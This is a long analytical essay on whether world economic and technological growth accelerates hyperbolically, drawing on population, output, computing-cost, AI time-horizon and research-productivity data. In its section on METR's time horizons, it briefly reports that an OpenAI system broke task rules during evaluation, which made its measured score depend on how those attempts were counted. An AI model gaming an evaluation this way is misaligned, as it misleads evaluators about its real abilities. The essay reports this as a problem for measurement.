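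Parents divide their resources between having more children and educating each one. While technology changes slowly, schooling brings little reward, so they choose larger families, and population and technology grow slowly together. Once technology changes quickly enough, educated children earn noticeably more, so parents have fewer children and educate each one more. This education speeds up technological change, which makes education still more valuable.

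Gradual causes can produce a sharp break in growth. Suppose, using invented numbers, that technology improves by 0.05% a year for every 100 million people, and that parents start paying for schooling once the rate reaches 0.4%. The rate rises only in step with the population until there are 800 million people. Schooling might then raise the rate to 1.5% within a few generations, even though the population has grown little. Parents who pay for schooling also have fewer children, which weakens the link from technology to population, so growth can settle at a steady rate instead of accelerating toward a singularity.

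In England, the switch to smaller families can explain only the later part of the rise in productivity. According to Bouscasse and colleagues, higher incomes began to go with fewer children in the late 19th century, almost three hundred years after productivity started to rise. Education could have helped earlier, since literacy increased greatly in the 16th and 17th centuries.

Naudé dates the worldwide break to 1700, the year after which GWP figures best fit a power law, a distribution in which a few very large values dominate. Smooth hyperbolic growth gives the same kind of distribution, because the time left before the singularity is proportional to y^(−B). The fit therefore does not distinguish a break from smooth acceleration. The GWP series also has so few data points before 1820 that few early dates could be tested.

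### Nielsen's claim that there was no take-off

Nielsen's 2015 paper on world population concludes that growth was hyperbolic from 10,000 to 500 BCE, from 500 to 1200 CE and from 1400 to 1950. He thinks economists have mistaken hyperbolic growth for stagnation followed by a take-off. If he is right, the take-off that unified growth theory tries to explain never happened.

The warning about the shape is sound, and it applies to anyone who dates the take-off by eye. But Nielsen needs three hyperbolas with gaps between them, which is much more complicated than one unbroken curve. The last begins around 1400, so even his account has a change in the growth path a few centuries before industrialization. Yakovenko, using the same kind of inverse plot, found a break near 1700.

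The close agreement between population estimates, which impressed Nielsen, is also weaker evidence than it seems. Guinnane shows that McEvedy and Jones deliberately kept their world totals close to earlier ones. Even a smooth population curve would not rule out an abrupt change in the economy. For example, coal transformed English energy use, which population counts cannot show.

### Evidence that would separate the three readings

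The most useful evidence would be reliable growth rates for the period between the start of farming and 1500. Roodman's fitted rule implies that world output grew by about 0.04% a year around 2900 BCE and 0.27% around 1400, a nearly sevenfold rise. Hanson's farming mode has a constant growth rate of 0.08% a year, and a single industrial break also implies little lasting change in the rate over this period. These predictions differ enough to test, but only with much better population figures. If an estimate at one end of a thousand-year interval is wrong by a factor of two, the growth rate is off by 0.07 percentage points a year, which is more than Roodman's entire rate for 2900 BCE. The estimates would also have to come from remains or records, without an assumed growth curve to fill the gaps.

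Researchers could learn more by repeating the English study for China, Italy and other places with long records of wages and population. They would need models that allow growth to rise gradually as well as in steps. Even if they found a sudden break in each country, the world total could still have accelerated smoothly, because the breaks could have come at different dates.

Data from 1500 to 1970 are less useful than their quality suggests, because Hanson's industrial transition is so gradual that it looks much like a hyperbola over those centuries. The two diverge only afterwards, when growth must keep speeding up under a hyperbola but can level off under a growth mode. World growth has not sped up since about 1970, which favours either a growth mode or a single break, though Hanson's model also predicted faster growth than the world has had. If growth rose well above its 20th-century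 peak and stayed there, the Industrial Revolution would no longer look like a unique event. Whether the new rate then held steady or kept rising would decide between growth modes and smooth acceleration.

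## Technological milestones and the performance of computers and AI

Population and output figures are too rough to settle how growth accelerated before 1500, so several writers have looked for acceleration in technology. Some list turning points such as language, farming and the computer, and measure the time between them. Others measure machine performance, such as calculations per second. Milestone lists reach much further back, in some cases to the Big Bang, but they depend on judgement about what counts as a milestone. Performance measurements are far more reliable, but they start only in the 19th century and cover a narrow range of technologies.

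### Lists whose gaps shrink

In 1947 the French philosopher François Meyer proposed a law of acceleration for both nature and human history. Roodman thinks he may have been the first to do so. For human history Meyer had only four dates, which he took to mark upswings in development: 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. The gaps are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, so each is roughly 40% as long as the one before. At that rate, the next upswing would have come in the 2010s, and infinitely many more would follow before 2200. But the pattern rests on only three gaps, and moving the third date to 1300 CE would change the ratios to 47% and 24%. Meyer explained the acceleration using Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, an argument Roodman dismisses as pseudoscience.

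In 2002 the physicist Theodore Modis combined thirteen lists of turning points since the Big Bang into 28 milestones, to depend less on one person's judgement. He assumed that all 28 were equally important, and that a milestone had added more complexity to the world the sooner the next one followed. An exponential curve and an S-shaped logistic curve could both describe the result. Modis preferred the logistic curve, which implied that change was already about as fast as it would ever be.

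The inventor Ray Kurzweil drew the opposite conclusion from much of the same material. In 2005 he plotted the events from fifteen lists, including Modis's, on one chart with logarithmic scales, where they lie close to a straight line. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a critical history of such forecasts, describes how his curve runs from the first chemical structures through life, brains and human technology to a "Singularity" in the mid-2040s. Kurzweil uses that word for the fusion of human and artificial intelligence, not for an infinite quantity. He accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but expects a successor to take over every time.

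Another physicist, Alexander Panov, compiled a list of about twenty turning points since the origin of life and found that each interval between them was about 2.7 times shorter than the last. In 2018 Korotayev fitted hyperbolas to Panov's list and to the one Kurzweil had taken from Modis. In both, the frequency of milestones was almost exactly inversely proportional to the number of years left before a singularity, which fell in 2027 for Panov's list and in 2029 for the other. Korotayev thinks the pace of change will begin to slow around then, rather than become infinitely fast.

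Two lists that agree to within two years are weaker evidence than they seem, because their compilers drew on the same general knowledge of history, and any bias in it would affect both.

### How memory can produce acceleration

People remember recent events better than distant ones, and this alone can make milestones seem to come faster and faster. Suppose people make one important invention every ten years for 12,800 years. Someone at the end of this period compiles a list of inventions, and an invention's chance of being included halves each time its age doubles.

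| Years before the compiler | Inventions made | Share that the compiler lists | Number listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,800–6,400 | 640 | 1 in 640 | 1 |
| 6,400–3,200 | 320 | 1 in 320 | 1 |
| 3,200–1,600 | 160 | 1 in 160 | 1 |
| 1,600–800 | 80 | 1 in 80 | 1 |
| 800–400 | 40 | 1 in 40 | 1 |
| 400–200 | 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 |
| 200–100 | 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 |

If each listed invention falls in the middle of its period, the gaps between them are 4,800, 2,400, 1,200, 600, 300 and 150 years. The list therefore shows hyperbolic growth with a singularity in the lifetime of the person who compiled it, although the true pace of invention never changed. Someone compiling a list in the same way a thousand years earlier would have found a singularity a thousand years earlier.

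Korotayev's fits look much like this example. The frequency of milestones follows the same formula, and the singularities fall within about three decades after the lists were compiled. If compilers wait to call something a milestone until it has proved important, the last gap is longer, which would easily explain a delay of that length.

People who compile lists of milestones also divide the recent past more finely. Farming can be a single entry, even though it developed over thousands of years and included taming cattle, breeding wheat and digging canals, while the telephone, the computer and the internet each get their own. Many early inventions in wood, fibre and hide have also rotted away without a trace.

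To make an unbiased list, compilers would need to fix a selection rule before looking at any dates. They might count an invention only if it raised energy use or population by a certain percentage, and they would have to group inventions the same way in every period. They would also have to correct for lost evidence, which is the hardest part. An easier test would be to compare lists from encyclopedias of 1800, 1900 and 2000. If the apparent singularity moves forward with the date of publication, it arises because people remember recent inventions better than older ones.

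Modis later used the milestones as evidence against Kurzweil. In 2022 he wrote that a runaway trend should have brought five new milestones since his original study, and that he had seen none. His logistic curve puts the next two around 2033 and 2078. Checking predictions against later events is a fairer test than fitting a curve to the past, but Modis still decides what counts as a milestone. Someone who accepted the smartphone, gene editing and large language models would already have three. None of this refutes the acceleration of world population and output, which is supported by other evidence, but the milestone lists add very little to that evidence.

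### The cost of a calculation since 1850

Measured performance is much less open to this bias because the unit stays the same. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared 253 devices, from pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006. His unit is the speed of a person calculating by hand, who needs about seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. He rated early machines by the time they took to add, later ones by formulas that included memory and multiplication speed, and still later ones by standard test programs, linking each measure to the next.

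Chaining measures in this way could have introduced large errors over a trillionfold improvement. To check, Nordhaus had a 1.7-gigahertz Dell computer perform a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. In this direct test it was 470 billion times as fast as a person, close to the 410 billion times given by the chained index.

The early data are weaker. Nordhaus found 32 technologies from before 1940, but considered the price and performance figures reasonably reliable for only 12. Performance also depended heavily on the operator's skill. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four events out of five.

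Between 1850 and 2006, the inflation-adjusted cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion. Almost all of the fall came after the Second World War. The table converts Nordhaus's rates into the time the cost took to halve.

| Period | Time for the cost to halve (years) |
|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | No statistically clear fall |
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 |
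| 1975–1985 | 3.2 |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 |

Nordhaus put the most likely date of the break at 1944, when electronic machines were replacing mechanical ones, though the data could not rule out neighbouring years. Before the war, the best machines were only ten to a hundred times as fast as a person calculating by hand. After the war, the cost of computing fell very quickly, then more slowly for three decades, and then faster than ever. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown. Progress was faster after 1980 than before, but the record looks more like a jump followed by large swings than a smooth acceleration.

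Official price indexes show much slower progress. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' price index for personal computers and workstations fell by 31% a year between 1993 and 2004, while Nordhaus's measure of the cost of computing power fell by 58% a year between 1990 and 2002 (both are continuous rates). One reason is that buyers of a modern computer also pay for a screen, a disk and software, which don't get cheaper as fast as computing power does.

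### Six measures and four curves

Nordhaus studied one kind of performance. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) tested more broadly whether progress was exponential. It used six series from a database that the engineers Koh and Magee published in 2006. Three measure how much information a device can store in a given volume, how fast it can send information and how fast it can calculate. The other three measure the same abilities per dollar. Five of the six begin in the 19th century.

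Nagy and colleagues kept only the record-breaking devices, meaning those that no earlier device had matched. They fitted four curves to each series:

- a single exponential
- two exponentials that meet at a break, with the date of the break chosen by the fit
- a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially
- a hyperbola

Their hyperbola follows the same rule as the population and output curves, so the doubling time at the current pace is

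doubling time = 0.693 × B × years left.

It therefore falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity. The exponent B could take any value, and a value of zero would have meant exponential growth. In all six series it was significantly above zero. The analysis also allowed for the tendency of a device that is unusually good for its time to have neighbours that are too, so the result does not depend on treating every point as independent.

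Nagy and colleagues could reject the single exponential in every series, but could not choose among the other three curves. A score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters ranked the two-exponential curve above the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the hyperbola above the double exponential in four, but the differences were too small to mean much. The singularity dates were so uncertain that the researchers considered them useless for timing.

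This dispute is unresolved, as it is in economic history, though the data here are much better. Nagy and colleagues rejected Nordhaus's view of the break as a technological revolution. They thought a model with two trends would probably predict badly, because anyone who allows one break cannot know when the next will come. That is a good reason to distrust the model's forecasts, but it isn't evidence against the break itself.

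### Computing since 2005

Doubling times for most measures of ordinary computer hardware grew longer, whereas they would have kept shrinking if the hyperbolas had continued to hold. Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014) collect several cases in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*. Processor clock speeds stopped improving exponentially in 2004. The capacity of memory chips quadrupled every three years for two decades, then doubled every two years from 1998, and doubled only once between 2006 and 2010. The price of hard-disk storage fell for about 30 years until floods in Thailand damaged factories in October 2011, then stayed fairly flat.

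According to Muehlhauser and Rieber, calculations per dollar were still improving exponentially in 2014. Most buyers care more about that measure than about clock speed. But forecasters who switch measures whenever one slows can nearly always find another that is still improving exponentially.

*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extends Nordhaus's approach to 2022. It matches the launch prices of central processors, the main chips in ordinary computers, to their scores on four industry tests. It also uses figures on graphics processors (GPUs), which perform many calculations at once and do most of the computing for AI. The table converts the paper's rates into halving times.

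| Period | Central processors | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 1.5 years | – |
| 2005–2015 | 3.4 years | 2.1 years (from 2006) |
| 2015–2022 | 21 years | 3.7 years |

The 21-year figure is an average that includes one test on which costs rose. Without that test, it would be about eight years. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and similar work may have pushed up the price of chips that do such work well, and the pandemic disrupted supply after 2020. In their abstract, they date the slowdown to the mid-2010s and not earlier, but their results for central processors also show a significant slowdown after 2005.

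Heat was an important cause of the slowdown. Until about 2004, engineers could fit more transistors onto a chip without using more power. After that, they could no longer keep raising clock speeds and turned to chips with several processors working side by side. GPUs take the same approach much further, which fits Kurzweil's idea that a new technology takes over when an old one slows. But GPU costs fell more slowly after 2015 than before. The cost of computing has therefore followed neither a steady exponential nor a hyperbola this century.

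### The length of tasks that AI can complete

Measures of hardware also miss improvements in what programs can do with it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures these improvements by the length of the tasks the systems can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mainly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. An AI system then tries each task several times. METR fits a curve showing how the system's chance of success falls as tasks take humans longer. The system's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

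A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long the AI system works. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, when AI systems complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

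In March 2025 METR estimated that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months for six years, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. METR updated the series on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best systems now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The increase from GPT-5's 2.3 hours to a 40-hour week is about four doublings in fifteen months, which is consistent with the new figure.

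The doubling time has roughly halved, which could reflect either super-exponential growth or a single switch to a faster exponential around 2024. METR uses an exponential because it fit systems released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. But that comparison leaves out most of the recent fast growth, so it can't show whether an exponential still fits best.

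Such a short series supports few conclusions. If the doubling time was 7 months at the start of 2022, the middle of METR's original period, and 3.6 months at the start of 2026, then under hyperbolic growth it would fall linearly and reach zero in spring 2030. If the second figure were 4.5 months, it would reach zero in 2033. If the doubling time instead switched once, from 7 months to a constant 3.6 months, it would never reach zero.

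The dispute became heated over *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 that included an accelerating curve. That August, the commenter β-redex pointed out in a discussion under *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) that the curve put the horizon for 80% success at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes. β-redex called this strong evidence against the model, and the curve did turn out to be too fast for that year. But a forecast that growth would continue at the old seven-month pace would also have been wrong, and by more with each new release.

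### How firm the time horizons are

Most errors in measuring how long tasks take people affect the level of the time horizon far more than its growth. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, all horizons double and the doubling time stays the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to account for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

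The estimated doubling time could be biased if METR gave its longest tasks to its best people. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and recent systems would seem to have improved less than they have. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

Cheating is a larger problem for individual results. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, its estimate depended heavily on how it scored attempts in which the system had broken the rules. The horizon was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). These estimates are more than four doublings apart, or well over a year of progress at the current pace. METR had already warned in May that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because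 its tests contained too few long tasks. It has since added longer ones.

The tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and Faisal reports that they still fall short of people where the work calls for judgement. The horizon therefore measures progress on clearly defined tasks, not the effect of that progress on the economy.

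### Why some measures have no growth rate

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, covers a wider range of abilities by combining scores on many different tests. Its basic formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D))),

where C is the capability of an AI system, D is the difficulty of a test and a shows how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. Epoch chooses the values that best match the actual scores. This makes it possible to compare systems that took different tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap.

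But the scores don't determine where zero is, because adding 100 to every C and every D leaves C − D, and therefore the predicted scores, unchanged. The size of a point is also arbitrary, because doubling every C and D and halving every a gives the same predictions. Epoch fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Percentage growth therefore has no meaning on this index. Suppose the best system scores 130, 145 and 160 in three successive years.

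| Version of the index | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Apparent growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 130 | 145 | 160 | 12%, then 10% |
| With 120 subtracted | 10 | 25 | 40 | 150%, then 60% |
| Rescaled to double every 15 points | 1 | 2 | 4 | 100% every year: exponential |
| Rescaled again, with 2 raised to the power of the row above | 2 | 4 | 16 | 100%, then 300%: super-exponential |

All four versions rank the systems in the same order and, with the formula adjusted to match, predict the same test scores. Nothing in the data makes one of them the true scale. Counts of people, dollars and calculations don't have this problem, because zero means none and 200 is twice as much as 100.

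Epoch's index can show whether AI systems are gaining points faster than before. In late 2025, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 8 points a year until spring 2024 and by about 15 a year since then. That near-doubling would remain if the scale had a different zero or unit, but it depends on the formula used to calculate the scores. If points near the top of the scale are easier to gain than points lower down, some of the apparent speed-up comes from the scale.

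Researchers can also pick a measure because it gives a neat curve. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019) reports super-exponential improvement in small arms, from bows to modern rifles, over some 800 years. The energy of the arrow or bullet did not follow this trend, but a combined measure of performance did. The study derived the formula for that measure and the growth curve together from the historical data. A regular trend is less surprising when researchers choose a measure partly because it produces one.

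METR's time horizon has a natural unit, since eight hours is twice as long as four, but the difficulty of tasks does not rise in proportion to their length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of length adds the same amount of difficulty. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best systems passed through most of the 2-to-30-minute range in about 2023 and 2024, so some of the speed-up that METR saw in those years may reflect the tasks more than improvement in the systems. The flat range cannot explain the fast growth since GPT-5, which was already past 30 minutes.

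## The leading economies, which have grown steadily since the 19th century

Economists usually take the United States as their example of a frontier economy, meaning one at or near the highest level of technology and income per person. US income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year since the Second World War, even though the cost of a calculation has fallen by a factor of trillions. The US record is the best evidence against the view that growth naturally speeds up.

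Roodman puts average growth in US income per person at 1.7% a year since 1820. Davidson gives about 2% for the frontier since 1900, and Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives around 2% for the past 150 years. At 1.7% a year, income grows 29-fold in two centuries. If the growth rate had risen with income as strongly as Roodman estimates that world output's growth rate rises with its size (a scale exponent B of 0.55), that 29-fold increase would have made growth more than six times as fast.

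### How the world sped up while the leader did not

The table gives average growth in percent a year, from Angus Maddison's *The World Economy*. The first four columns of figures are for income per person, and the last is for GWP.

| Period | United States | Western Europe | Japan | World | GWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 1870–1913 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
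| 1913–1950 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 1950–1973 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 8.1 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 1973–1998 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

American growth rose a little after 1870 and has stayed between 1.6% and 2.5% in every period since. Davidson considers the Great Depression the only real exception to the trend. He notes that growth was less regular in England and in Western Europe as a whole, so the case for steady growth at the frontier depends heavily on the United States.

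World output, by contrast, grew five times as fast in 1950–1973 as in 1820–1870. Part of the increase came from population growth, and much of the rest came from catch-up. A poor country can grow quickly by adopting machines and methods that already exist elsewhere. If rich countries produce half of world output and grow by 2% a year, and growth in the other half rises from 1% to 6%, world growth rises from 1.5% to 4%, even though the rich countries are growing no faster. The boost fades as poorer countries catch up, as happened in Japan.

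Researchers at the University of Groningen continue Maddison's work. Bolt and van Zanden (2024) describe the latest revision in *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*. Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2024) lists this revision as current until April 2027. Comparing incomes between countries requires a benchmark, a year for which someone has compared prices in both places. Bolt and van Zanden kept Maddison's 1990 benchmark, added one from 2011 for recent decades, and adjusted the figures before 1940 to fit a comparison of the United States and Britain in 1909.

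Such revisions have little effect on the long-run average. If the estimate for 1820 were 20% too low, average growth over the next two centuries would be off by only 0.1 percentage points a year. The same error in the estimate for 1913 or 1950 would change the growth rate between those years by half a point, so small differences between the rows of the table are unreliable. The new data also include income estimates for 13 countries from centuries before the Industrial Revolution. GGDC's *The Maddison Project* (2024), the Groningen centre's announcement, reports pockets of growth before 1820 but no acceleration in the world economy until after that year.

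Figures for income per person also don't show that growth in total US output has slowed. By Roodman's figures, US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. If income per person had grown by 1.7% a year in both decades, growth in total output would have fallen from 4.6% to 2.4%.

### Why output stopped turning into people

In Kremer's explanation of the earlier acceleration, better technology raised output, output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The demographic transition broke this loop. Death rates fall first, as food, sanitation and medicine improve, and population grows quickly for a while. Then birth rates fall too, even though parents can afford to feed more children than ever. Davidson dates the change to about 1880 in the leading economies, after which people had fewer children as output rose.

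Two other feedback loops remained, but neither was strong enough to make growth accelerate. Economies invest some of their output in machines, which produce more output, but each additional machine adds less when the number of workers stays the same. Under the common assumption that capital has an exponent of one third, doubling the machines raises output by only 26%. Economies also invest in research, but research has become harder, for reasons explained below.

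The transition reached poorer countries much later, which helps explain why growth at the frontier levelled off around 1900 while growth in world output kept rising until about 1970. *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) reports that births worldwide fell from 3.78 a year per 100 people in 1950 to 1.71 in 2025. The rate is now 0.63 in China and 0.46 in South Korea. Goldin's *Babies and the Macroeconomy* finds that fertility fell below the replacement level of 2.1 children per woman in some countries as early as the 1970s, while in others it stayed higher until the 1990s and then plummeted.

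Economists disagree about why people choose smaller families. In one influential account, from unified growth theory, parents trade off having more children against educating each one. Other accounts emphasise taxes and transfers, which some economists partly blame for low fertility in Europe. Goldin argues that fertility fell much further in some countries than in others, to fewer than 1.3 children per woman, because those countries grew rich very fast after a long stagnation. Women's opportunities changed within a generation, while expectations about who does the work at home changed more slowly.

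If higher income itself reduces births, the old loop will stay broken however rich the world becomes. If births fell because of a mismatch between women's careers and the division of housework, they could recover once the mismatch ends. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) cites research that raises this possibility for Japan and parts of Europe. It also mentions that groups with many children may come to make up more of the population, as the ultra-Orthodox have in Israel, where they have had more than seven children per woman in recent decades. Neither effect has yet reversed the worldwide fall in births.

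### A model in which growth depends on the number of researchers

Breaking the loop explains why growth stopped accelerating, but not why it held steady instead of fading. The best-known explanation for the steady growth is Jones's semi-endogenous growth model. Growth is endogenous because it comes from research, which the model describes, but only "semi" endogenous because the long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given.

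Write A for the stock of ideas and R for the number of researchers. Ideas are nonrival, so income per person depends on the whole stock and not on ideas per person:

income per person = A^σ × share of people who make goods.

The exponent σ measures how much ideas matter for production. New ideas come from researchers:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β).

Here λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of discovery. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. It equals 1 − φ in Kremer's more general equation, where φ measures how much existing technology helps research.

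For A to grow at a constant rate, R^λ and A^β must grow equally fast, so that they cancel out. R^λ grows λ times as fast as R, and A^β grows β times as fast as A. The growth rate of A must therefore be λ/β times that of R. In the long run the share of people doing research cannot keep rising, so R grows at the same rate as the population, n. Since income grows σ times as fast as A,

growth rate of income per person = γ × n, where γ = λσ/β.

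Suppose λ and σ are 1 and β is 3, so γ is one third. If the number of researchers grows by 3% a year, income per person grows by 1%. If the number stays constant, ideas and income still grow, but more and more slowly. To keep the growth rate constant while A doubles, the economy needs eight times as many researchers, because 2³ = 8.

As in Kremer's theory, ideas cross borders, so the formula applies to the total for all the countries that produce new ideas, not to each country separately.

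### Eighteen times as many researchers for each doubling

The model depends on β being above zero. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tested whether it is. The paper measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of a technology by the effective number of researchers working on it. If β were zero, research productivity would stay constant and more researchers would mean faster growth.

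Computer chips are the most famous example of falling research productivity. From 1971 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or grew about 35% a year, a pattern known as Moore's law. Intel, Samsung and other firms sustained this steady growth only by greatly expanding their research. Eventually each doubling took more than 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s, which means that research productivity had halved more than four times. Had productivity stayed constant, the expanded research effort would have made chip density grow 18 times as fast.

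The same pattern appeared in crop yields, in treatments for cancer and heart disease, and in data on individual firms. In the US economy as a whole, research effort has grown severalfold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has remained stable or declined.

Chips are a mild case, because their density rose so much. Jones converts the figures into a β of about 0.2, which means each doubling of density raised the research needed for the next doubling by only about 15%. For corn and soybeans, β is around 6 or 7, and for the whole economy it is about 3.

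Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on an early version of the study, questions its benchmark of a constant percentage gain per researcher, because a 1% gain is a larger absolute improvement in an advanced economy than in a primitive one. The objection is strong for chips, since a researcher today adds far more transistors to a chip than one in 1971 did. It is weaker for the economy as a whole, because with β at 3, even fixed absolute improvements have become harder to make.

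A β of 3 is also awkward for Kremer's account of the distant past. In his general formula, B = ψ − (1 − α)(1 − φ), 1 − φ becomes 3. If ψ, the effect of population on research, is 1 and α is two-thirds, B is exactly zero, so the loop between people and ideas would have produced only exponential growth. The result is sensitive to α, since raising it to 0.8, which makes land less important, gives a B of 0.4. Modern estimates also may not apply to early inventions such as the plough. Roodman points out that when output feeds every input, growth can accelerate even as the returns to research fall, though the steeper the fall, the stronger the other feedbacks have to be.

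### Where the two percent came from

With γ at one third and the American labour force growing by about 1% a year, Jones's formula gives long-run growth of 0.3% a year, compared with the actual 2%. To explain the difference, he broke down average growth since 1950 by source.

| Source of growth in US income per person | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More schooling per worker | 0.5 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
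| Talent and other resources better used | 0.3 |
| A larger share of workers in research | 0.7 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 |

Schooling is the best documented of these sources. Average education rose by a little less than a year per decade in the 20th century, from about 4 years to 13, and each year of school raises a worker's productivity by 5% to 7%. The figure for better use of resources comes mainly from a study of declining discrimination against women and Black Americans, and Jones calls it very uncertain. Ideas contributed about one percentage point in total, which Jones split between the last two sources by choosing a value for γ, so the division is partly an assumption.

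Every source of income growth except population growth must eventually run out, because years of schooling and the share of people working in research both have upper limits. Schooling in the United States has already levelled off. Growth in the number of American researchers slowed from 3.4% a year between 1981 and 2003 to 2.1% between 2003 and 2018. If nothing replaces these sources, incomes that used to double every 35 years will eventually take more than 230 years to double.

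The slowdown could be a long way off. Jones calculates that growth falling from 2% towards 1% would get halfway there in 14 years if β is 3, but would take about 200 years if β is 0.2. Many more people could also do research. Fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people are researchers, and women made up less than 12% of American inventors in 2016. Tripling the number of researchers would eventually raise incomes by 44%, and multiplying it by seven, as China, India and other countries develop, would raise them by 91%. Jones discusses artificial intelligence as another possible source of researchers.

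This account explains the average growth rate better than it explains why the rate has stayed steady. Schooling, employment and research rose for separate reasons, and nothing in the model makes their contributions add up to about 2% a year, decade after decade.

### Why steady growth is the harder thing to explain

Roodman generalizes this difficulty. As his simulated economies illustrated, constant growth appears in standard models only when economists assume it, whereas accelerating growth can arise without being assumed. The growth rate stays constant only if the yearly addition to some quantity is proportional to the quantity raised to a power of exactly 1. The rate falls over time if the power is lower and rises without limit if it is higher.

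Many models therefore include an exponent of exactly 1. Paul Romer's 1990 model has it in the production of ideas, which amounts to setting β to zero, and the evidence on research productivity counts against that. Robert Lucas's 1988 model has it in education. Jones objects that a child whose parents have twice as much education would then have to learn twice as much in each hour of school. In Lucas's model, rising schooling would also have made growth accelerate during the 20th century, but growth didn't accelerate.

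Jones puts the exponent of 1 in population growth, where it has a physical basis, since living things reproduce in proportion to their number. Roodman agrees that this is sensible but finds it hard to reconcile with the American record, in which population growth fell to a quarter of its former rate while income per person stayed on its trend. Jones can reply that Americans also use ideas from abroad, and that more schooling and research made up the difference, but the model then no longer gives a simple explanation of why growth has been steady.

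Roodman concludes that steady growth may be a departure of a century or two from the longer acceleration, or a stage on the way to slower growth. The obvious objection is that the steady record is much better evidence, because it consists of yearly statistics for a rich modern economy, while the acceleration depends largely on guesses about ancient populations. Davidson accepts this objection for near-term forecasts but gives the longer record more weight for forecasts that reach further ahead.

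Most economists extrapolate from the steady growth record. In a survey that Davidson cites, the experts expected income per person to grow by an average of 2.1% a year until 2100, and all of them thought it 90% likely that growth would stay below 5%. But the survey gave them growth rates only for 1900 to 2000 and included no questions about faster growth. Their answers therefore add little evidence beyond the 20th-century record.

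More than a century of steady growth in the leading economies shows that rising wealth and better technology do not automatically make growth accelerate. How useful this record is for long-range forecasts depends on whether the causes of the steady growth will last. If Jones is right about those causes, most will not, and growth would be expected to slow. For growth to accelerate again, another feedback loop would have to replace the one that the demographic transition broke.

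### If the population shrinks

Jones (2022) models what happens if the world's population keeps falling, as it eventually would at the fertility rates of most rich countries. In his model, income per person levels off while the population gradually disappears. He calls this the "Empty Planet" result.

The reason is that the amount of research still to come is limited. If there are a million researchers now and their number falls by 1% a year, they and their successors will do no more than about 100 million researcher-years of work, however long the decline lasts. Suppose income per person starts out growing by 1% a year while population falls by 1% a year. Income per person eventually levels off at 2.7 times its present level if ideas do not get harder to find, but at only 1.6 to 1.9 times if they get harder to find at about the rate that Bloom and colleagues measured.

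If population instead stays constant, income rises without limit, though ever more slowly. The long-run outcome depends on whether families eventually average slightly more or slightly fewer than about 2.1 children. This result comes from the model and is not a forecast. The model assumes that population decline never ends and that only people can do research. The United Nations does not expect world population to peak until the 2080s.

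### Low birth rates and growth since 1950

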